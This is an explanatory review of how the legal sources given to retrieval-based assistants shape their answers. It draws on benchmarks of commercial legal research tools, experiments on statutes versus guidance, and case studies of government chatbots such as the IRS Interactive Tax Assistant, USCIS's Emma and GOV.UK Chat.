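The report does not cover the products that Magesh and colleagues tested. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, as LawSites reported. Every vendor had the right to withdraw, so weak performers may be missing from the results. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

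### Unemployment law across the states

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) offers clearer evidence of what happens when a library leaves out a type of legal source. The researchers compared the multi-state survey features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI with the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which some of them had helped to build. They used LaborBench, a set of 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. The answers come from a survey that US Department of Labor attorneys spend more than six months compiling each year.

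Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly, Lexis+ AI 64% and STARA 83%. When the researchers checked 181 cases in which STARA had apparently found a law that didn't exist, 135 of the laws were real but missing from the government's survey. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers checked the commercial tools' errors less thoroughly, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison.

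The commercial tools erred in opposite directions: Westlaw's tended to answer yes, and Lexis+ AI tended to answer no. For example, many states have an alternative way to count the earnings of workers who don't qualify for benefits under the usual formula. The government's survey listed 38 such states, Westlaw's tool 49 and Lexis+ AI 19. Depending on the product, a legislator's adviser would conclude that nearly every state does this or that only a minority do.

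That is a systematic slant, but its source is unknown, because neither company discloses exactly which statutes its tool searches. Other features of the products also make the library's effect hard to isolate. Westlaw limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context that Lexis+ AI received. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, though the library had presumably stayed the same.

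STARA's errors are easier to trace because its authors know it searched only state statutes. Some states, including Utah, Oregon and Nevada, let people claim unemployment benefits while looking only for part-time work, but the rule appears in regulations or agency policy, which STARA did not search. A person in Utah who relied on such a tool might wrongly conclude that they had to look for full-time work or lose their benefits. Afane and colleagues note that errors like this reflect the materials searched, not bad legal reasoning. They don't count these errors separately from other misses, some of which were caused by STARA's keyword filters.

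A library of statutes can also mislead by including too much. Michigan's code still contains a benefits formula for claims before October 2000, and STARA reported it as the state's method. California and Washington have laws authorising a programme that lets unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business, but neither state has an active programme. STARA answered "yes" for both, which was correct under the survey's rules because they counted authorising laws. That answer wouldn't help someone who wanted to enrol, and an agency's guidance page would probably have been more useful to them.

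### What the assistants search now

The 2024 division between a primary-law assistant and a practice-guidance assistant has blurred. Thomson Reuters' March 2026 help page, also titled *Skill*, links AI-Assisted Research and a newer feature called Deep Research to Westlaw's primary law. According to the page's list of limitations, the corresponding Practical Law feature now draws on both practice guidance and Westlaw's primary law, although the page's opening description mentions only the guidance. If the list is right, rerunning the 2024 questions would probably produce far fewer refusals.

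Thomson Reuters has also extended Deep Research, which plans a search in several steps and writes a report, to Practical Law. It launched the feature in Britain in January 2026 (Legal IT Insider, *Thomson Reuters expands CoCounsel Legal to UK*) and in the United States the following month. Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal Monthly Insider* (2026) says it retrieves "authoritative guidance and templates", and Thomson Reuters (2026) compares using it to working alongside a Practical Law editor. A report built from templates seems more likely to lead with tasks than one built from court decisions. Comparing the two versions of Deep Research would test this and be a good follow-up to the 2024 comparison, but no such test appears to have been published. The company's main product, CoCounsel Legal, combines Westlaw, Practical Law and the customer's own material, according to Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel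 Legal features*.

LexisNexis changed its assistant's name to Lexis+ with Protégé in February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ AI*. The company's *Lexis+ with Protégé* lists the assistant's current sources, which include primary law, commentary, practice guidance in 25 areas, web and news content, and the customer's own documents. Vincent now belongs to the legal software company Clio and searches the collection Clio acquired with vLex, according to *AI legal research comparison for small law firms*, a page by its competitor Thomson Reuters.

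With libraries this broad, whether an answer relies more on statutes or checklists depends less on which documents the vendor owns than on which ones the system ranks highest for the question. Thomson Reuters' *Legal research meets generative AI* states that legal tools look first for applicable primary law, but gives no figure for how strongly they favor it.

The library can also vary between customers of the same product. In April 2025, Thomson Reuters included up to three Practical Law results among the supporting materials for an answer, but only for customers with access to Practical Law. Now that firms can connect their own files, an assistant at one firm may draw on a partner's cautious memo about a point of law while the same assistant at another firm draws on a standard form. An outside tester with an ordinary account would see neither document.

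## What happens when the legal texts given to a model are changed

No one appears to have published an experiment that would settle the question raised by the tenant example. A researcher would collect a few hundred legal questions from members of the public and have one model answer them twice, once from legislation and once from practice guidance, then count how often each set of answers states a duty and how often it suggests a practical step.

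The claim that a library of statutes turns practical advice into legal duties rests on indirect evidence. Several teams have changed the legal texts given to a model while keeping the model and the questions the same, and their results show that the texts can change the model's conclusions and the authorities it cites. But most of these teams scored only whether the answers were right, so we still largely have to infer whether the texts also change what the model tells someone to do.

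Some projects include parts of the missing design. *QBR* (2025) answers the public's legal questions from legal-education documents, because ordinary people find statutes and court decisions hard to understand. *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* (2023) compared the explanations GPT-4 gave with and without access to sentences from court decisions, but these explanations were for legal professionals.

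### Full legal texts against lawyers' guidelines

Wardas and Matthes (2025) came closest to the missing experiment in *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts*. They gave the same models either full legal texts or lawyers' short summaries of them. The models had to label 891 contract clauses as valid, void (without legal effect) or unfair (seriously disadvantageous to one side but not definitely void). Lawyers had judged 112 of the clauses void.

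Each model judged the clauses under up to three conditions: with no legal text, with the full text of relevant laws and court rulings, and with 24 "examination guidelines". The rulings averaged more than 3,700 words each, and the guidelines averaged 27. Under one guideline, a clause in standard terms is void if it generally prohibits employees from assigning their claims to someone else. The researchers put the texts straight into the prompt, so a poor retriever can't explain the results.

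GPT-4o found 27% of the void clauses when given no legal text, 37% when given the full texts and 80% when given the guidelines. The guidelines also led the models to call more clauses void overall, including some that were not. The table shows approximately how many clauses each model called void, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Model | No legal text | Full laws and rulings | Lawyers' guidelines |
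|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 | 57 | 134 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 119 | 75 | 130 |
| Grok-2 | 153 | 68 | 184 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85 | 110 | 142 |

An employer who used GPT-4o to check these contracts would have received more than twice as many warnings when the model was given the guidelines as when it was given the laws and rulings behind them. The choice of legal text therefore affected the model's advice as well as its accuracy.

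The comparison favors the guidelines, though. Two practising lawyers wrote them by sorting the void clauses in this dataset into groups and stating one rule for each group, so the guidelines come close to an answer key. The guideline prompts also included all 24 guidelines for every clause, while the full-text prompts included only the relevant sources for void clauses and two sources chosen partly at random for other clauses. Some of the extra warnings may therefore come from the number of rules in the prompt rather than from how lawyers write. The guidelines also aren't practice guidance in the usual sense, because they state when a clause is void but not what to do about it.

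The results are more suggestive for unfair clauses, which no court would strike out but a practical adviser would want to raise in a negotiation. GPT-4o recognised 46% of them with no legal text, but only 34% with the full texts and 30% with the guidelines. The other three models in the table also recognised fewer with the guidelines than with no legal text. Twenty-four rules about void clauses may have led the models to miss problems that no rule covered. However, the drop is weak evidence, because all the models were bad at this task and most of the clauses they called unfair were not. Wardas and Matthes suggest that lawyers spot unfair clauses more through practical experience than through scholarly knowledge.

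Every model also had to explain each verdict. The researchers published these explanations but did not analyse them, so others could still check whether the guidelines changed how the models described a problem to the reader.

### A statute without its precedent

Leaving out one important document may do more harm than supplying a document in the wrong style. Kannan's *Reasoning Over Recall* (2026) reports that the combined accuracy of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on legal questions fell from 87% without retrieval to 78% when the system supplied the relevant statute but withheld the court decision that controls how it applies. Kannan calls this "statutory myopia", a tendency to rely too heavily on the text in the prompt and disregard case law learned in training.

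The 239 questions came from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Ninety-four concerned hearsay, 95 asked how distinctive a trademark was, and 50 asked whether a court had jurisdiction over a defendant. Kannan's *Technical Setup of "Reasoning Over Recall"* describes a database of federal rules, constitutional amendments and important Supreme Court cases. The retrieval system blocked one controlling authority for each topic.

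The largest fall, 21 percentage points, was on hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that what it says is true. American courts generally exclude it, but Rule 803 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lists exceptions, such as a remark made in the shock of a startling event. In *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a criminal defendant's constitutional right to confront witnesses can exclude a statement even if an exception would admit it. According to Kannan, models without retrieval applied *Crawford* from their training, but models with Rule 803 in the prompt followed the rule and treated the evidence as admissible.

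If the overall figure weights every question equally, the hearsay questions account for nearly all of the nine-point fall, and accuracy on the other two topics fell by only about one point on average. In that case, the general claim about statutes depends heavily on one area of law.

It is also not certain what went wrong on those questions. Kannan describes the task as deciding whether evidence is admissible under the rules and the constitution. But in LegalBench's hearsay task, models decide only whether evidence counts as hearsay, which a court decides before considering any exception or constitutional bar. If Kannan used LegalBench's answers unchanged, *Crawford* can't be the reason the models were marked wrong. Perhaps Rule 803 led them to answer whether a court would admit the evidence instead of whether it was hearsay. That would be a framing effect, because the retrieved document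 would have changed which question the model answered.

Instructions changed the size of the effect. Kannan told the models to reason as one of three kinds of judge. "Textualists" had to interpret strictly by ordinary meaning and ignore consequences, "purposivists" had to advance the law's broader purpose, and "legal realists" had to put real-world impact, fairness and public policy above rigid rules. Accuracy fell by up to 12.1% for the textualists and by as little as 3.8% for the legal realists. Comparing these extremes exaggerates the typical gap, but the results suggest that a vendor's hidden instructions could make an assistant more or less dependent on the texts it retrieves.

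The study has no condition in which the models received both the statute and the precedent. The 4,302 trials that Kannan reports are exactly the product of 239 questions, three models, three personas and two conditions. This gap is serious because if accuracy had recovered when *Crawford* was added to Rule 803 in the prompt, the missing precedent would be the likely cause of the fall. Without that comparison, it remains possible that any retrieved text might have distracted the models. Distraction is especially plausible for the trademark and jurisdiction questions, because the legal tests they involve come mainly from court decisions and a statute adds little to them. Adding a condition with an irrelevant statute of the same length would have helped to separate the two explanations.

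Even so, the danger the study describes is realistic, and the tenant with the broken boiler could face it. Section 11 of the Landlord and Tenant Act does not require the tenant to report a fault, but English courts have held that the landlord's duty to repair something inside the home normally begins only when the landlord knows about the fault. An assistant given the statute but not the case law could state the duty correctly without advising the tenant to report the fault. In this case, adding case law to the corpus would make the advice more practical.

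### One body of doctrine in several forms

Courts rarely apply a broad right straight from its text. They use doctrine, a set of established tests and concepts. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Shyamkrishna Balganesh's view that doctrine works partly as a framing device, directing a judge's attention to some aspects of a dispute and making others secondary or irrelevant. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for example, a judge who hears a protester's complaint asks in turn whether the right to assemble applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified and what should follow. These questions give the judge little reason to dwell on whether the protest was wise.

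The researchers tested whether doctrine also influences language models. They used 13 recent decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on Article 11, which protects freedom of assembly. Each model read the Court's short summary of the facts, predicted whether the Court would find a violation and wrote a judgment giving reasons. The doctrine came from the Court Registry's published guide to Article 11.

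The models worked under six conditions:

- They received the facts alone.
- They received the facts and a short explanation of the four-stage test.
- They received up to 20 passages from the guide, chosen by an ordinary retriever.
- They received material from a knowledge graph, a network that links each stage of the test to its legal questions, example cases and principles.
- They received the passages and the graph material side by side.
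- They received an outline in which GPT-5 had combined the two, with the decisive questions marked.

The table gives the average results of seven models, counting GPT-5 twice because it ran at low and high reasoning effort. The reasoning score runs from 0 to 1 and comes mostly from other language models, which graded the judgments on eight criteria.

| Material supplied | Outcomes matching the Court | Reasoning score |
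|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 73% | 0.64 |
| Explanation of the test | 75% | 0.64 |
| Passages | 80% | 0.68 |
| Graph | 87% | 0.71 |
| Passages and graph, side by side | 90% | 0.71 |
| Combined outline | 96% | 0.78 |

The second row is the most informative about framing. Telling the models which questions to address, and in what order, made almost no difference on average to their conclusions or reasons. They had probably learned the four stages in training. The gains came when they received the content of the doctrine, such as what the Court had said about each stage and in which cases.

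The reasons improved most in their use of precedent and in how clearly they identified their sources. These two criteria make up 25 of the 100 points in the reasoning score. Without retrieval, the models could state general principles but not supply the specific citations a judgment needs. The graders rewarded references to particular paragraphs, so a model with the guide in its prompt had an advantage. Engel and colleagues also report a "composite" score on which retrieval appears to help much more. But for answers without retrieval, the published composite scores are only three-quarters of the reasoning scores, although the two should be equal under the paper's formula. The gains in the table are therefore a better guide to the effect of retrieval.

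The averages don't show how much the models differed. With passages from the guide, GPT-4o went from 10 correct outcomes out of 13 to all 13, while GPT-5 at high reasoning effort fell from 11 to 7. The researchers ran each test three times, which was sensible because, according to the paper, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do not accept the zero-randomness setting, though Kannan reports using it with both. Even with repeated runs, 13 cases on one right can't show whether strong models generally do worse with passages or whether GPT-5 happened to go wrong on a few of these cases.

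Better reasons also didn't guarantee better conclusions. When the models had only the facts, judgments with higher reasoning scores were more likely to match the Court's outcome. With the passages, this relationship disappeared and may have reversed. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest reasoning score in that condition but agreed with the Court in only 6 of the 13 cases.

Some of the results may also be due to the decisions being in the models' training data. This can't be true of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose training data ended before the Court decided any of the 13 cases, but it may be true of the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 13 right from the facts alone. The combined outline could have passed knowledge of the decisions on to the two older models, because GPT-5 wrote it for all of them. GPT-5 was instructed not to predict the outcome, but it still chose which questions were decisive.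 The increases for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with passages alone are better evidence because they don't depend on that outline.

All the doctrine came from the Court's own guide, and the researchers compared the answers with the Court's decisions, so it is unsurprising that the guide moved the models closer to the Court. Using a police manual on public order or a campaign group's guide to protesters' rights would have tested whether a different account of the same right can move the models' reasons away from the Court's.

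### State law, Wikipedia and casebooks

*GPBam*, the German exam benchmark, changed the content of the corpus more directly. Its 81 cases are practice papers for the state law examination, and each requires a complete legal opinion. The model solutions cite 52 provisions on average. Nearly 39% of their citations are to state law, so a corpus of federal law contains only 54% of the provisions they cite. Adding Bavarian law raises this to 91%.

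Yet when five models wrote essays with each corpus, this addition changed their average scores by only −0.8 to +1.8 points out of 100. The retriever rarely found the Bavarian provisions, as described in the first part of this reference.

The researchers also bypassed the retriever and gave seven models the provisions cited in the model solution. Scores rose by 2.2 to 5.9 points compared with no retrieval. When they gave three of the models only the names of the provisions, without the wording, the gain nearly vanished. So the wording of the provisions helped, but having the right law was only a small part of writing a good opinion.

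The essays' citations changed much more than their grades. Without retrieval, Google's Gemma 4 cited 11% of the provisions in the model solutions and scored 32.9. Given the full text of those provisions, it cited 31% and scored 38.3. Someone who looked only at the scores would miss how differently the essays used the law, and could likewise miss changes in advice whose overall quality barely changes.

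The prompt may have reduced the effect of gaps in the corpus. It warned models using retrieval that the selection was incomplete, that state law might be missing and that a provision could apply even if it did not appear. Kannan describes no such warning in the prompts for the myopia study. A short warning might therefore prevent some of the harm from an incomplete corpus, although neither study tested its effect separately.

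*GPBam* can't show how practice guidance would have affected the models' essays, because its corpus left out 1,476 sets of administrative rules, which tell German officials how to apply the law. The closest substitute was a collection of 38,966 headnotes, short summaries of the points in court decisions, most of them written by a publisher's editors. Giving models the headnotes in place of statutes did not significantly improve their essays.

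The benchmark offers one reason why a search of a mixed library may not draw evenly on its sources. Terms that lawyers use when discussing such cases, including the principle that builders must show consideration for their neighbors, appeared in 38.5% of court decisions but only 0.39% of statute passages. A search that uses these terms would presumably favor decisions and commentary even if the library held far more legislation.

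*LRAGE* (2025), a tool for testing legal RAG systems, compared legal collections with Wikipedia. The table shows the accuracy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three sets of LegalBench questions. The casebooks collect cases and commentary for law students.

| Corpus | International citizenship | New York judicial ethics | Personal jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 69.4% | 54.7% |
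| Wikipedia | 59.4% | 68.7% | 59.9% |
| Court and tribunal decisions | 55.5% | 70.9% | 56.2% |
| Casebooks | 51.3% | 69.9% | 66.1% |

No collection was best on every topic. On personal jurisdiction, one of the topics in Kannan's study, the casebooks beat the decisions by about ten points. This fits the result for German contracts, where lawyers' summaries helped more than the laws and rulings behind them. Casebooks explain how a test works and walk through examples, while a decision may spend most of its length on one dispute. But on citizenship, the casebooks didn't help and Wikipedia helped most, perhaps because it covers the subject better.

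In a Chinese test that asked models to predict the criminal charge from the facts, a collection of past cases raised the score from 27.2 to 41.2, while Wikipedia lowered it to 22.8. On the criminal-law questions of the Korean bar exam, the small model's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 12.5% with statutes and precedents and to 15% with Wikipedia. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 50% with the statutes and precedents. The same corpus can therefore help one model and harm another, so results from testing a corpus with one model may not hold after the model is upgraded.

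These questions have fixed answers, so they leave little room for a shift in emphasis. But the results give reason to doubt that primary law is always the safest choice. A developer who excludes explanatory material to make an assistant more reliable may make its answers less accurate as well as less practical.

### Everyday questions and the French codes

For *Open French Law RAG*, a small experiment at Harvard, Mukk, Queffelec and Cargnelutti wrote ten questions from the viewpoint of an American with no legal training, including who should pay for damage that wild boar do to a maize field and whether a cow can count as real estate. GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered each question in English and French, with and without retrieval, which gave 80 answers. The team ran the tests in the fall of 2023, so the models are now very old.

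The corpus held more than 800,000 articles of French codes, laws and regulations, but no court decisions. None of the answers cited a court decision, even when the question called for one, and none cited guidelines, administrative reports or legal scholarship. Because half of the answers came from models without access to the corpus, the tendency to cite only legislation must have come at least partly from training or from the wording of the questions. The researchers suggest that instructions to use other kinds of source might have changed this.

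The effect on framing is easier to see in individual answers. One question was whether a rabbit farm needs an environmental authorization. With retrieval, GPT-4 answered in English that it does and listed what the farmer must do, such as fit the farm into the landscape, limit noise, ventilate the buildings and control smells. The retriever had found a ministerial order setting technical rules for rabbit farms that need an authorization. But whether a farm needs one depends on thresholds such as the number of rabbits, and some farms need only make a declaration. Someone planning to keep a few dozen rabbits would have read a list of duties without learning that they first needed to check the threshold.

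Another question was whether it is legal to build a house within a kilometre of the coast. Without retrieval, GPT-4's answer in French suggested looking at local planning documents and asking the town hall for a *certificat d'urbanisme*, which sets out the planning rules for a plot. Queffelec, the legal scholar who assessed the answers, noted that this did not answer the question but was valuable advice. With retrieval, GPT-4's answer in English applied provisions that cover only overseas territories. Llama 2's answer in one language used a rule about lakes, and its answer in the other used a rule that had expired in 2016.

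The coastal answers are the closest published example of the shift from practical steps to legal rules, because the question stayed the same and retrieval was the main change. They are still only an anecdote, since GPT-4's two answers were in different languages and a person picked them out for comment. Of the 160 retrieved excerpts, 114 were irrelevant, so poor retrieval may explain the result better than the type of document does. A better retriever might have found the article on planning certificates, and an assistant limited to legislation could then have given the same practical advice.

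Retrieval had mixed effects on accuracy too. The number of completely accurate answers rose from two to six out of 40, but inaccurate ones also rose, from three to seven. Answers containing invented material fell from 23 to 13. Logically coherent answers fell from 35 to 28, partly because the models worked irrelevant provisions into their replies.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2023), a Chinese team, had noticed a simpler form of this problem in *Lawyer LLaMA*. They built a model to answer questions about marriage law, with a retriever to find relevant legal articles. When they placed the retrieved articles next to a user's question, the model tended to quote all of them, whether or not they applied. They mixed irrelevant articles into the training examples to teach the model to ignore them, and added a warning to the prompt that some articles might not be relevant.

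Huang and colleagues note this tendency and urge developers who add outside material to make sure their models can filter out what is irrelevant. The tendency also suggests one way a corpus of statutes could make advice more legalistic. If a person asks how to tell their spouse they want a divorce, and the system always adds three articles of the marriage code, a model that quotes whatever it receives will produce an answer about the code, even if it would not otherwise favor law over practical help.

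Later models seem to be more selective. In the Harvard tests, GPT-4 and Llama 2 ignored irrelevant excerpts a little less than half the time. In *GPBam*, no model cited more than about 41% of the provisions in the reference solutions, even when it had received nearly all of them. This comparison is loose because the exam prompts contained dozens of provisions, and quoting three articles is easier than quoting fifty. An assistant that gives its model only a few passages may still be closer to the conditions under which the 2023 model quoted everything.

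## Government assistants that answer from plain-language guidance

Agencies write plain-language guidance so that people can follow the law without reading it. An assistant that answers from such guidance may well be more practical than one that answers from statutes, but it can leave out a condition or exception that decides whether someone owes tax or keeps a right. The most detailed study of this problem covers US federal agencies, and its main examples are from before those agencies let language models write answers.

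*Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (2025), a chapter of Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky's book *Automated Agencies*, covers research from 2019 to 2023 on the tools that federal agencies used to explain the law to the public. The two law professors examined every agency and concentrated on two tools with millions of users. The Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA), from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), takes a taxpayer through a series of set questions and ends with a screen headed "Answers". Emma, the chatbot of US Citizenship and Immigration Services, lets people type a question in their own words. It then identifies the topic and returns the agency's text about it, with links.

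Neither tool used a language model to write its answers. Emma used AI to interpret questions, but staff had approved every reply in advance. Many simpler government chatbots followed scripts or menus. The study shows what agencies leave out when they turn law into short text for the public, which is the kind of text that newer assistants retrieve. It does not show what a language model does with a retrieved passage.

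Blank and Osofsky call the problem "simplexity", which occurs when an agency explains complex law in clear and simple terms without pointing out the complexity or changing the law to remove it. For example, an agency's web page might list three of a tax deduction's ten conditions without mentioning that there are others.

Their 2023 article, also called *Automated Agencies*, describes how they put questions to the tools and compared the answers with statutes, regulations and court decisions. In the fall of 2021 they also held ten interviews with officials from the IRS, the immigration service, the federal student aid office and the agency that supports government technology. They didn't interview users. They report examples rather than an error rate, so the study shows that answers depart from the law but not how often.

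### An eight-month trip

Blank and Osofsky asked Emma, "Can permanent residents leave the United States for eight months?" Emma answered that permanent residents are free to travel and that a trip of less than a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status". It added that people who did not intend to live in the United States permanently would lose that status, and it explained which documents to carry.

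The answer was reasonable as advice about permanent residence. But many permanent residents hope to become citizens, which normally requires living in the country continuously for five years. Under the regulations, an absence of between six months and a year breaks that continuity unless the applicant can convince the agency otherwise. The trip could therefore disrupt an application for citizenship, which brings the right to vote and protection from deportation.

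Emma opened a page on the agency's website with its first answer. The page contained the warning, but inside a tab headed "What if my trip abroad will last longer than 1 year?", where someone planning eight months away had little reason to look. Emma also offered a link about the physical presence rules for citizenship. Clicking it produced a reply that did not mention long absences but opened another page that did.

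One commercial assistant's omission of the California appeal deadline may be a similar case, because the vendor's library should also have contained the warning. The cause is clearer with Emma, which answered the question only as one about residence status. An immigration lawyer would probably have asked whether the client wanted to become a citizen. For a resident with no such plans, the short answer was sufficient.

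### A swimming scholarship

In an example about ITA, a student's parents want to know whether her university swimming scholarship is taxable. Under the university's letter, she must compete and may have to help with fundraising. One of ITA's questions is how much of the scholarship was payment for services she had to perform to receive it. The parents choose "All", and after a few more questions ITA's answer is that the scholarship is taxable.

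In a 1977 ruling, however, the IRS treated an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the university would not cancel it when the student could not take part, for instance because of an injury. ITA's questions did not cover this, so a family that followed its answer could pay tax it didn't owe.

The ruling might not help the student in this example, because the invented letter also makes her scholarship depend on her fitness and health, so an injury might end it. Blank and Osofsky claim only that the family could have had legal grounds for leaving the scholarship out of their daughter's income. A tax adviser would want to check whether those grounds existed, but ITA's flat answer gave the parents no reason to.

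ITA's answer also suggests that plain guidance doesn't always lead to practical advice. Simplifying the law made the answer more certain but no more practical, because ITA gave a legal conclusion without the test behind it.

Other simplifications favored the taxpayer. ITA told a car salesperson that the cost of a business degree was deductible. Courts had allowed such deductions in some cases and refused them in others, and ITA's yes-or-no questions did not cover the facts that might decide the matter.

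### Who bears the risk of a wrong answer

A taxpayer who claimed that deduction and lost would have little protection. Courts have held that informal guidance cannot change what the tax statutes mean, so the IRS may argue against its own tool's answer. The IRS may also impose a negligence penalty. A taxpayer can defend against the penalty by showing a "reasonable basis" for the claim, but ITA is not on the regulations' list of sources that can supply one. The IRS did tell ITA users that the answers were not "written advice", but few people would recognise that phrase as a warning about penalties.

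Some officials told Blank and Osofsky that users did not really rely on the tools, which only repeated information from the agency's website. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. By that standard, Emma's answer about the eight-month trip was accurate and at worst off topic.

The agency may expose a mistake in a user's favor when it challenges a claim, but mistakes against the user usually go unnoticed because officials don't look for deductions that people failed to take. People with lawyers can avoid both kinds of mistake, so Blank and Osofsky expect the harm to fall mainly on those who consult only the tool.

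### The case for short answers

Officials defended short answers because, as one put it, "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content". In usability tests, people read an answer and then asked a question it had already answered. The Plain Writing Act also requires federal agencies to communicate clearly and concisely. An incomplete answer may do more good than a complete one if people act on it but would stop reading the complete one halfway.

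The alternatives to these assistants are also poor. In 2021, IRS staff answered only 11% of the calls they received, and some of the agency's publications are hundreds of pages long. Reaching a person doesn't guarantee a better answer either. When auditors phoned the Canada Revenue Agency with general questions about individual tax, they got accurate answers only 17% of the time, according to *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres*, a report by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada.

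Blank and Osofsky accept much of this and don't claim that automated guidance is uniquely bad. They object that agencies don't weigh what they lose by simplifying. Agencies judged the tools largely by user surveys and by how often a tool had to answer "I don't know", and neither measure would reveal a missing exception. They also argue that a warning can be brief. An agency could add a notice that the law is unsettled, with a link to the relevant case. The IRS has used a caution symbol for this purpose in a printed guide.

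The reply is convincing about testing but less so about warnings. People who skip half of a short answer may also skip the warning, and a study without users can't show whether they would. Still, Emma could have covered the citizenship problem in one sentence, such as "Trips of more than six months can affect a later application for citizenship", which would probably not have put many people off.

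### What the Administrative Conference adopted

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that recommends improvements to how other agencies work, had commissioned a report from Blank and Osofsky. It adopted its recommendations on June 16, 2022, as the Federal Register (2022) records. There are twenty of them in ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022). Among other things, agencies should:

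- be open about the limits of an answer when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts, and link to the underlying law where practicable;
- correct the tools promptly and keep a public archive that explains the changes;
- publish the questions and responses of tools with programmed answers;
- let users obtain a dated written record of the conversation;
- announce prominently if they reserve the right to depart from a tool's answer.

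Publishing every response would let outsiders check a scripted tool such as ITA completely, but it can't work the same way for an assistant that composes a new answer each time.

Blank and Osofsky wanted stronger protection for users. They thought an agency should stand by any statement its tool gives to everyone in the same words, such as Emma's statement about travel. They would not bind the agency to answers that depend on what the user enters, because a taxpayer could enter false details to get a convenient result. But they thought anyone who reasonably relied on either kind of answer should be safe from penalties.

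ACUS asked agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence. According to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025), some agencies have since improved their disclaimers and record-keeping. Accuracy testing appears to lag. Glover's *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (June 2026) reported that a Treasury watchdog had told the IRS to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its collection service's chat tools.

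### How GOV.UK Chat uses guidance

Unlike Emma and ITA, Britain's GOV.UK Chat is a RAG system. The government launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) puts the guidance on the site at 80,000 pages. An October 2025 record from the technology department, DSIT, gives an estimate of about 100,000 pages in the corpus, out of more than 700,000 on GOV.UK. A filter removes document types that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. The system then instructs one of Anthropic's Claude models to ignore its training data and use only GOV.UK content.

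The team also influences which guidance the model sees. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that staff reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and gave each a weight that affects its rank in search results. The system splits pages at their headings and sends each passage to the model with its headings. This should help with exceptions, because a paragraph that applies only to one group arrives with the heading that identifies that group.

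Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that people in the pilots said the answers gave them step-by-step lists and helped them decide what to do next. One would expect such answers from a corpus of guidance, but the model's instructions to write in GOV.UK's style also shape them, as does a second check that filters out anything that amounts to advice. The assistant can therefore list the steps for claiming a benefit, but it isn't meant to recommend whether a particular person should claim.

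The developers report that accuracy rose from 76% in their earliest benchmark to 90%. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers that failed addressed only part of the question. This is a better test than a faithfulness score because an answer that omitted an important condition could fail. But the developers check facts against GOV.UK rather than the law, so an answer can still pass if it leaves out an exception that the guidance page also leaves out.

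Officials can thus simplify the law when they write guidance, and the model in a RAG system can simplify it again when it summarises that guidance. The 90% figure covers only the model's part, and the developers do not report missing conditions separately from other gaps.

### Three tax questions

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes in detail three answers that handle conditions differently.

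The chatbot did well when LITRG asked whether someone with £5,000 in bank interest needed to file a tax return. It gave the correct £10,000 threshold for savings income, explained that other circumstances could still require a return and encouraged the user to check them.

LITRG also asked, as someone with a pension of £33,000, whether the heating payment had to be paid back. The answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so a pensioner who also has a little rental income might have to repay. The chatbot did suggest checking total income against the threshold, but only further down, so someone who stopped after the first sentence would have missed it. Since the answer included the condition, the problem was probably the order of the answer rather than the corpus.

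When asked about giving a house to a sister, the chatbot wrongly answered that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax without having received any money. LITRG does not report which pages the chatbot retrieved, so the mistake could have come from the guidance, the retriever or the model.

LITRG's results suggested that the chatbot was less than 90% accurate on tax, but LITRG gives no score and acknowledges that its sample was small. It advises British users to read the whole answer, follow the links and take screenshots, and reminds them that they remain responsible for getting their tax right. Americans who consult ITA likewise can't simply blame the government for mistakes.

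### Beyond Britain

Canada has replaced a scripted assistant with one that generates answers. Its tax chatbot, Charlie, used to choose from prepared replies (CFJC Today, 2025). In the auditor general's test, Charlie answered two of six tax questions correctly, while other public AI tools answered five, according to Particle.news' *Auditor General Rebukes CRA's $18 Million 'Charlie' Chatbot for Inaccurate Answers*. Charlie's replies also gave little context. Six questions are too few for a firm comparison, but Charlie's wrong answers show that a tool can be unreliable even when every reply is approved in advance.

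The tax agency introduced the generative version in November 2025 and reported that it was about 90% accurate in tests before release. The agency also said it would have to review all the transcripts to determine precisely how many real questions the chatbot had answered correctly (Unpublished, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, 2025).

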